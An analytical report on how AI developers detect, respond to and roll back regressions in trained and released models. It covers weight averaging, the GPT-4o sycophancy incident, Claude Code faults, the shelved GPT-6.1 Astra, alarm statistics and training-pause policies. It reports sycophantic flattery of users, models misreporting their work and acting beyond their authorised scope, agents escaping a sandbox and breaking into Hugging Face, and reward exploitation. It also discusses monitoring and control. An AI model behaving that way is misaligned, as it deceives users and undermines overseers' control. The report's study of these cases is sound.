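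Weight averaging needs no old training data. If W₀ holds the original weights and W₁ the fine-tuned ones, the combined model has weights

$$W=(1-\alpha)W_0+\alpha W_1$$

where α sets how much of the new training to keep. Huang and colleagues compared a version of this method, WiSE-FT, with their own, which undoes selected changes. Their method gives each weight the score

$$S=|\Delta W|-\overline{|W_0|}\,\frac{|\Delta W|}{|W_0|}$$

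where ΔW is the change made by fine-tuning and the bar marks the average size of the original weights in that matrix. The method keeps the changes with the highest scores and resets the other weights to their original values. It favours large changes to weights that were already large, because big relative changes to small weights seem more likely to damage old abilities.

The table shows Llama-3-8B's average score on the four tests of general ability, followed by its score on the newly trained task.

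| Trained task | Fine-tuned | Weights averaged | Changes partly undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 14%, 89.0% | 43%, 88.9% | 62%, 89.7% |
| Winogrande | 17%, 82.0% | 50%, 83.0% | 62%, 82.4% |
| WikiQA | 12%, 96.6% | 13%, 95.8% | 63%, 96.4% |

The original model scored 62% on the general tests. Averaging recovered more than half of the loss after training on RTE or Winogrande, but almost nothing after WikiQA. Averaging also failed on WikiQA with a second model, Qwen2-7B, so a team can't rely on it without testing the result.

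Undoing selected changes brought the general score back to about its original level in all three cases, with almost no loss on the new task. This suggests that even a severe regression can be easy to repair if the team has the original weights. However, the evidence comes from the method's inventors, and the general score covers only four benchmarks.

### Changing the data or the reward

Rollback won't prevent the same regression from recurring if the next round uses the same recipe. In reinforcement learning without reference answers, this is partly because training strengthens whatever the model already prefers. He et al. found that this helps if the model's confident answers tend to be right, but fails badly if they tend to be wrong.

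They also found that training on a small dataset could avoid the collapse. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) finds that collapse gets worse as the number of training problems grows. It explains that updates for different problems can push the model in the same direction and add up. Removing this shared push prevented one form of collapse, but another shared pattern then took over in the network and accuracy still suffered. Forecasts made at the start of training ranked runs by risk, but they were right no more often than a rule that always predicted collapse.

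A more reliable source of reward may help more than a smaller dataset. Early evidence from He and colleagues points to sustained improvement when the reward comes from checking answers, in tasks where checking is easier than solving. New problems can also help. After their stopping rule ended self-training, Wang and colleagues added outside maths problems similar to those the model had been getting wrong, and the average score on seven maths benchmarks rose from 53.6% to 55.7%.

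## How quickly have developers noticed regressions in released models?

When a released model has a regression, people use the worse version until someone notices and reverses it. OpenAI and Anthropic have published dates for several such regressions, which took between four days and almost five weeks to reverse. Only one, in OpenAI's GPT-4o, came from fine-tuning. Anthropic's came from software, settings and prompts, but they show how long a real decline can go unexplained even while users are complaining. In a more recent case, OpenAI found the problem before release.

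### GPT-4o, April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and made it sycophantic, or too eager to please. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. The company tests many small training changes separately, then combines them into one updated model. This update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One of them added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. A post from a few days earlier, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too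 much focus on short-term feedback.

Three kinds of check could have caught the problem before release:

- Offline tests, which use fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. None of those required for release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance.
- In an A/B test, which gives a small number of users the new version and compares their reactions with other users', people seemed to like the update.
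- Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Sycophancy was not an explicit part of their testing, and some were more worried about changes in tone and style.

The update scored well on its metrics, but a few experts had misgivings. OpenAI released it anyway, mainly because the trial users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

The A/B test was a poor check for this fault. It relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which training had also used as a reward, so a model that had learned to please its raters would do well on the test too. The expert testers gave the only known warning before release. Their warning is hard to weigh because OpenAI doesn't report how often they had similar doubts about updates that turned out fine.

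| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI starts releasing the update |
| Friday 25 April | The release is complete, and OpenAI monitors early use and feedback over the next two days |
| Sunday 27 April | OpenAI concludes that the behaviour is unacceptable and changes the system prompt late that night |
| Monday 28 April | OpenAI starts a full rollback to the previous version |
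| Tuesday 29 April | Free users have the old version back, and paying users are due to get it later that day |

The system prompt is the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. Changing it reduced much of the harm while OpenAI prepared the rollback, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new faults. The last row of the table comes from The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

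OpenAI therefore took about three days to recognise the problem and about five to fully reverse the update. That is fast compared with the cases below, but ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. OpenAI hadn't announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, so users who noticed a difference had little information about the cause. The company has since committed to treating behaviour problems as a reason to block a release, even if the only evidence is qualitative and the A/B test looks good.

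### Claude Code, March and April 2026

Claude Code is Anthropic's programming tool, in which Claude reads and edits a user's code. In the spring of 2026, users complained for weeks that it had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to changes in a setting, some software and the system prompt. None of the three changes was fine-tuning, and InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) notes that the model's weights were unaffected.

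| Change | Start | Reversed or fixed | Days | What the checks had shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March | 7 April | 34 | A slight loss of quality, which Anthropic accepted |
| Bug that kept deleting Claude's earlier reasoning | 26 March | 10 April | 15 | Code reviews, automated tests and staff use missed it |
| Prompt that limited the length of answers | 16 April | 20 April | 4 | Several weeks of internal testing found no regression |

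A better test could hardly have shortened the longest delay, because Anthropic already knew about the loss in quality. Its own tests had shown that medium effort gave slightly less intelligent answers than high effort, but much faster ones for most tasks. Anthropic misjudged how much users would mind, and they began to complain soon after the change. It first tried to make the setting more visible, with notices at startup and a selector, but most people stayed on the default. Anthropic restored the higher setting only after more complaints.

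The second change was supposed to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session that had been idle for over an hour. Because of a bug, the software deleted it again on every later turn. Claude had less and less record of why it had made its earlier edits, so it seemed forgetful and repeated itself. The bug only appeared in sessions that had been idle, which ordinary automated tests might never include. Two unrelated experiments at Anthropic also made the bug harder to reproduce, and the company took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

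Anthropic later gave the faulty code to two of its models for review. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it could see all the relevant code, but Opus 4.6 did not. This test covered a single bug that Anthropic already knew about, and the company doesn't say how many false alarms such reviews raise.

The third change told Claude to write at most 25 words between tool uses and 100 words in a final answer, unless the task needed more detail. After the complaints, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt to see what each one did, and ran a broader set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic doesn't report the size of this test or how many others showed no drop, so outsiders can't check whether the result could be due to chance. If 10% of answers changed between right and wrong, a paired test would need about 690 questions to detect a 3-point drop reliably. The result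 is more believable because both models showed a similar drop, and deleting one line from a prompt has so little downside that fairly weak evidence justifies it.

The changes also obscured each other. The lower effort affected everyone who kept the default, while the bug affected people who returned to old sessions, and for 12 days both were active. Anthropic says that the combined effect looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. It had started investigating in early March, but at first could not tell the complaints from normal variation in feedback, and neither its tests nor its staff could reproduce the problems. (InfoQ's headline calls all three changes overlapping, but by Anthropic's dates the third began six days after the second had ended.)

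Overlap can also make a successful fix look like a failure. Anthropic restored the higher effort on 7 April, but the bug stayed active for another three days. A user with an old session might still have found Claude forgetful and concluded that the effort setting had not been the problem. The same confusion could arise after a round of fine-tuning if the company changes the prompt or the serving software in the same week. Testing each change separately helps to find the cause, as it did with the lines of the prompt, but it isn't enough. The GPT-4o changes had passed their separate tests and seem to have caused problems in combination.

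### Claude's serving faults, August and September 2025

The three infrastructure bugs described at the start had caused a similar episode the previous summer. Anthropic gives these dates:

| Fault | Start | Fixed or rolled back | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August | 4 September | 30 |
| Foreign characters and syntax errors appeared in answers | 25 August | 2 September | 8 |
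| A compiler bug sometimes removed the most probable next word | 26 August | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 | 9 and 17 |

Anthropic confirmed the compiler bug only in Haiku 3.5 and suspected it in Opus 3. Its report gives both 25 and 26 August as the bug's start date, but the status notice quoted by Willison (2025) gives 26 August.

Users began to complain in early August, when the first bug affected only about 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. At that rate, a random sample of 100 requests would have had a 55% chance of including an affected one, and a reviewer might still have seen nothing wrong with the answer. Anthropic opened an investigation in late August, after the complaints had persisted and become more frequent. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic sent many more requests to the wrong servers. Complaints jumped that day, but the company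 didn't immediately connect them with the change.

The share of requests also understated how many people were affected. About 30% of Claude Code users active in this period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server, and the system then tended to send their next messages to the same server. Some users therefore got a run of bad answers while others noticed nothing, which made the complaints seem contradictory.

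Anthropic's usual evaluations, spot checks and trial releases to small groups all failed to stop these faults. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. The compiler bug was especially hard to reproduce because it could appear or disappear depending on whether debugging tools were switched on. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden the bug until engineers removed it, believing they had fixed the underlying cause.

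The fix for the wrongly routed requests was ready on 4 September but did not reach all of Anthropic's own platform until 16 September, 42 days after the bug began. Anthropic marked the episode as resolved the next day in its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025).

Anthropic admitted that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations and promised to run more sensitive ones continuously on its production systems. If those tests covered only the programming interface (API), they would probably have missed the Claude Code problems seven months later, because the API worked normally throughout. After those problems, Anthropic said that more of its staff would use the exact public version of Claude Code.

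### GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026

On 28 September 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The fullest account is Mint's reprint of the article, *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said in an interview quoted there that the model had regressed in two areas compared with its predecessor and wasn't reliable enough to release.

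One of the two areas was honesty. The model did not always tell users truthfully what it had or hadn't done. The other was what OpenAI calls scope authorisation. The model went ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes turned to outside tools even when that might be unsafe. But it had improved at writing, finishing difficult tasks without help and not giving up too easily. Jain described a trade-off between staying within scope and persisting with difficult tasks. Training for persistence might therefore have caused some of the overreach, but none of the reports establishes this.

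Other reports are less specific. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, a Reuters story, says the model showed more deception than its predecessor but doesn't say whether it had become worse on scope. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Jain saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope and how it reported its work. These accounts are consistent with the *Journal*'s, but the claim that scope regressed is based on one paraphrase of one interview. None of the three articles gives test scores, so the size of either regression is unknown.

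Whether GPT-6.1 counts as a regression also depends on which model it is compared with. Its predecessor was presumably GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had claimed was better at staying within its authorised scope than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6.1 could therefore be worse than GPT-6 in this respect and still better than GPT-5.6.

OpenAI caught the regressions early in the sense that it stopped the model before the public could use it. The reports don't say when during training the regressions began, when a test first revealed them or how long staff had already been using the model, so the detection time can't be compared with the other cases. In a separate incident with a different model, Mint reports that OpenAI's monitoring took no more than 15 minutes to flag an agent that had got around internet restrictions. A rise in the rate of deception is harder to detect quickly than a single forbidden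 action because it only becomes clear over many tasks.

OpenAI later released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. In a safety report quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reported that both models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. OpenAI had also found that the models were worse at resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals). It adjusted what they would refuse, but according to thezvi this only partly fixed the problem. A developer can thus detect a regression before release and still release the model with some of it remaining.

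### Why these cases can't give a detection rate

Outsiders mostly learn about a regression when users complain loudly enough for the company to explain itself. Suppose that two developers each produce 20 regressions:

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Caught before release and never disclosed | 14 | 2 |
| Noticed by users and disclosed | 3 | 3 |
| Never noticed by anyone | 3 | 15 |

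Developer A catches 70% of its regressions before release and developer B catches 10%, but the public sees the same three reports from each.

The real record has the same gaps. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness by May 2025, and its two posts cover the one it had to withdraw. The other four may also have caused regressions, even though there are no similar posts about them. Anthropic wrote in September 2025 that it doesn't usually share so much technical detail about its infrastructure. The *Journal* calls the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra a rare case of a major developer abandoning a release over safety, but developers may also abandon models without telling anyone.

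The published detection times are also a biased sample. Companies can't report how long a fault lasted if nobody found it, which makes the average published delay too short. They also have little reason to publish a long report about a fault they fixed within an hour, which makes the average too long. There is no way to tell which effect is larger. Obvious changes are probably over-represented too. Millions of people could notice that ChatGPT had started to flatter them, but far fewer would notice a slow loss of accuracy in a rarely used language.

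To estimate a detection rate, a developer would have to record every update, the result of each check before release, and any regression it found later, including by retesting old versions. The record would have to include updates that turned out fine so that the developer could count false alarms. The published accounts from OpenAI and Anthropic contain no such record.

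## When does a warning leave people enough time to act?

In the product cases, users already had the worse version when the developer noticed. A team that is still training can do better if it responds before the damage becomes costly to reverse. The clock starts when the regression begins, and the team's steps have to fit within the time available:

$$t_{\text{wait}}+t_{\text{further tests}}+t_{\text{diagnose}}+t_{\text{decide}}+t_{\text{act}}<t_{\text{damage}}$$

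The first two terms, the wait for the next test and the time taken by any further tests before the alarm goes off, make up the detection delay. The other three are the time people need to find the problem, agree on a response and carry it out.

Lead time starts at the warning, so only the last three steps have to fit into it. Suppose a warning comes two rounds before the damage, the median lead time in Zhang's TinyStories experiment. The team has 12 hours if a round takes 6 hours, and 48 hours if a round takes a day. A team that needs 16 hours for those steps would be in time only in the second case, even though the signal is equally good in both.

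Testing may be the slowest step. In the textbook figures given earlier, a CUSUM alarm takes about 10 checks to detect a drop of one standard error. With one check per six-hour round, detection takes about 60 hours, and the 16-hour response brings the total to about 76. With ten checks per round, the total falls to about 22 hours, 16 of which are the response.

The deadline also depends on how many versions of the model the team keeps. If it keeps only the four latest and rounds take six hours, the last good version is deleted 24 hours after the start of the round that caused the regression. Storing more versions is a cheap way to get more time. For a model that writes its own training data, the deadline can come as soon as the damaged version starts writing that data. For a product like Composer, which can go out to users after every round, the deadline is the next release.

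### What people add to an automatic rule

An automatic rule compares a score with a limit someone chose beforehand. If a coding model gains 10 points on code and loses 6 on poetry, a rule that rejects any loss of more than 5 points will reject it. A person may reasonably decide that the trade is worth it. Because people can also use that discretion to excuse a regression when it is convenient, the team should record each exception and keep the old baseline for the next round.

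People can also look for the cause. Reading twenty failed answers may show that only their format has changed. Software can do some of this work, though someone still has to choose the fix. For example, *Piccolo*'s agents traced a drop in performance on arts questions to the training mix.

The training target can be wrong. When Composer learned to avoid risky edits, its reward did not reveal the problem, and people had to change the reward. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) sort 1,250 papers partly by who validates each improvement. They note that this scheme takes the objective as given, so it can't show whether the criterion is still right. They also report that self-rewarding systems learn to exploit their own judges.

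OpenAI paused internal use of a model built for long tasks after several incidents, then turned the failures it had seen into new evaluations. The company says that improving on those evaluations led to safer behaviour in real use.

### Approval, pause or rollback

A team can involve people at three different points.

| Arrangement | When people step in | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| A person approves each round | Before the next round starts | Extra review time |
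| Training pauses automatically until a person reviews it | After the alarm, with training stopped | Idle time until the review ends |
| The system rolls back and reports it afterwards | After the old version is back | All training since the old version, unless the team kept the rejected one |

Requiring human approval before each new round gives people the most control, but they have to review healthy rounds too. With six-hour rounds and a two-hour review, the training hardware is idle for a quarter of the time. If faster hardware cuts the round to one hour, the cycle shrinks only from eight hours to three. Human review has also become the constraint in Anthropic's software development as Claude writes more code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. A team can avoid the idle time by starting the next round during the review and discarding it if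 the reviewer rejects the previous one.

If training pauses automatically, people can diagnose the problem and decide what to do after the damage has stopped growing, so only detection and the pause itself have to happen before the deadline. OpenAI has a partly manual version of this for security alerts during training. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company aims to send an alert within 30 minutes after a concern surfaces. If the teams responsible can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Once someone gives the order, research workloads stop producing output within 35 seconds, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

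In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a restricted test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later replayed the incident with an improved monitoring system to estimate how much warning it would have given. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that an alert would have come about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the break-in. That would have been ample time for a pause. But OpenAI improved the system after the incident and knew what had happened, so the replay is weak evidence of how quickly the system would catch a new kind of failure.

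The September incident described earlier shows that fixing a problem can take much longer than noticing it. The alert came within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI then kept its most advanced training paused for 11 days while it strengthened its safeguards. If training had continued during the repair, a 30-hour lead time would have been far too short.

These alarms looked for single forbidden actions. Detecting a 2-point loss of accuracy as quickly would require the team to run hundreds or thousands of test items in 15 minutes.

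Automatic rollback is the fastest response to a warning, but also the easiest to get wrong. A broken answer parser could make the system discard a model that has not regressed, and a faulty training recipe could make it retrain, regress and roll back repeatedly until somebody reads the reports. Automatic rollback makes most sense for a released product, where the old version is known to work and every hour of delay affects users. During training, a pause gives almost the same protection and lets people choose the remedy.

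### How many alarms are real?

Suppose that 5 of every 100 checks involve a real regression. A test that detects 80% of regressions will catch 4 of them. If it has a 5% false-alarm rate, it will also raise 4.75 false alarms in the 95 healthy checks. Only 4 of 8.75 alarms, or about 46%, are real. In general, if p is the share of checks with a real regression, s the detection rate and α the false-alarm rate, then

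$$\text{share of alarms that are real}=\frac{ps}{ps+(1-p)\alpha}$$

The table keeps the detection rate at 80%.

| Checks with a real regression | 5% false-alarm rate | 1% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14% | 45% |
| 5% | 46% | 81% |
| 20% | 80% | 95% |

As a team gets better at avoiding regressions, a larger share of its alarms will be false, even though the test is as good as before.

If the team runs one check per six-hour round and pauses for 16 hours after every alarm, 100 rounds contain 600 hours of training and 140 hours of waiting, more than half of it caused by false alarms. The team could instead follow each alarm with a one-hour confirmation test of the kind described earlier, with the same 80% detection rate but a 1% false-alarm rate, and resume training if the test finds no drop. This would cut the waiting to about 61 hours, and nearly 99% of the confirmed alarms would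 be real, but the second test would also dismiss some real regressions.

When most alarms are false, nurses and pilots tend to respond more slowly, or to ignore or silence some alarms, a problem called alarm fatigue. This probably applies only partly to training teams. A nurse may hear hundreds of alarms in a shift while caring for patients, whereas the team in this example gets about nine in 100 rounds and can run another test before deciding. But stopping an expensive training run may annoy colleagues, so a few embarrassing false alarms could make a reviewer hesitate or raise the threshold.

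Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic's systems flag about 100,000 transcripts of AI agents' work each week for further automated review, and that about 50 of the most serious cases, or one flag in 2,000, reach a human. Reviewers can read 50 cases properly, but they rely on the software to rank the rest correctly. The reported figures don't include how many of the 50 turned out to be real problems.

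### How fast is the work speeding up?

If AI systems run more of the training, people may have less time for each decision. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that developers publish how much of their AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how much computing power goes to each purpose.

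Anthropic measured AI involvement in its research and development on a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, where AI at least collaborates, and none was at AL5. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform.

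These are Anthropic's own figures, based on Slack messages and other internal records. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that there is no standard method for such measurements and that AI systems may be judging work that AI produced. Some of the rise could be due to newer models rating AI contributions more generously.

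METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and also found that development was speeding up. It estimates that benchmark scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, used mainly as an assistant, but considers this share very uncertain. The benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to check, so they may exaggerate the real improvement.

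Outsiders can't fully check these conclusions. METR says in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, replying in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check but says the details could help others go faster.

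None of these figures gives the length of a fine-tuning round. Progress could double because each round achieves more or because a company runs more rounds in parallel. Neither would shorten a two-round lead time, though more parallel rounds would give the same reviewers more alarms. If rounds became twice as fast, a 24-hour lead time would shrink to 12 hours, and the team that needs 16 hours would have to respond faster or pause fine-tuning first.

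Even deciding whether a limit has been crossed can be slow. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its 15 July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR published this judgment on 5 November, almost four months after 15 July. A capability threshold is harder to assess than a drop on a fixed test, but a team with a vague limit could also end up debating whether it had been crossed during a training run.

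### What developers now promise

OpenAI has published the most specific plans for checks during training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September 2026, argues that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally, this would be a safety case, a full argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, as used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls that standard an "aspirational north star" and is still working on a framework to codify the practices.

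IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* describes several guidelines that deal directly with time. An on-call person should receive high-priority alerts, and the run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges one within a set period. Several senior people should review each safety case, and any of them should be able to veto the run. Developers should also be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model, such as writing training data or grading answers, and remove its effects, which would help with self-training.

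These guidelines concern misaligned behaviour and don't commit OpenAI to a pause if a model gets worse at French or chemistry. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that they also cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) extended the approach to the rest of development. A model now needs a safety review before internal use and another before release, and OpenAI says it requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. The company accepts that this slows its releases.

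Formal policies are less specific. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies its risk processes to the company's released models and, for some risks, to models used internally. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, evaluation typically takes place before deployment, during training and after deployment. These policies deal with severe risks, so a team that wants to protect ordinary abilities has to write its own rules. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal systems so that they can verify safety practices and report incidents.

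### Is early intervention worth the cost?

Testing takes compute and staff time. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the inference compute it covers, and that the tighter security around it has significantly delayed research. Regression tests can use far less compute, depending on how long the answers are. Suppose testing takes 5% of each round's compute and, as before, catches 4 regressions in 100 rounds. The tests then use as much compute as 5 rounds of training, so each catch has to save at least 1.25 rounds to make up for it. If the regressions would otherwise have gone unnoticed for ten rounds, testing saves eight times the compute it uses. If the next routine evaluation would have found them anyway, testing may not be worth the compute.

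Stopping early can also mean missing later gains. The rebounds on TRACE showed this, and Lin's gated runs are weak evidence for it. If the team has saved the full training state, a mistaken pause only delays the run. The team can also let the run continue without releasing the model while a larger test finishes.

A monitored score can become a target even if nobody trains on it. Suppose a faulty recipe produces a regression every time, and the test misses 20% of regressions. A team that reruns the recipe with new random seeds until one version passes has a 67% chance of getting a pass within five attempts. The team should therefore count its attempts, treat repeated failures as evidence against the recipe, and keep a final test that plays no part in earlier decisions. Under a similar precaution in OpenAI's guidelines, automated graders should not see a model's written reasoning, so that training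 doesn't teach the model to hide its intentions there. But OpenAI's experience with tests built from real failures suggests that improving on a monitored test can sometimes bring real improvement.

The strongest argument for waiting is that a team may lose little by detecting a regression late if it has kept its old checkpoints. This is often true for unreleased models, as in the self-training runs by Wang, Li and colleagues. A team in that position may do better with a large, reliable test every few rounds than with small, noisy tests that keep interrupting the work. The argument is weaker if a rollback would also lose useful gains, or if other models now use data that the damaged model generated.

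Restoring a saved checkpoint helps much less once people are using the model. OpenAI could give ChatGPT users the old GPT-4o back, but it could not undo the advice the sycophantic version had already given them. Agents with tools can cause outside harm even before release, as in the attack on Hugging Face during an internal evaluation. When the only risk is wasted training, a team can weigh the cost of testing against the cost of compute. But it needs the test result before it releases a model or gives it access to outside systems, even if that means a delay.
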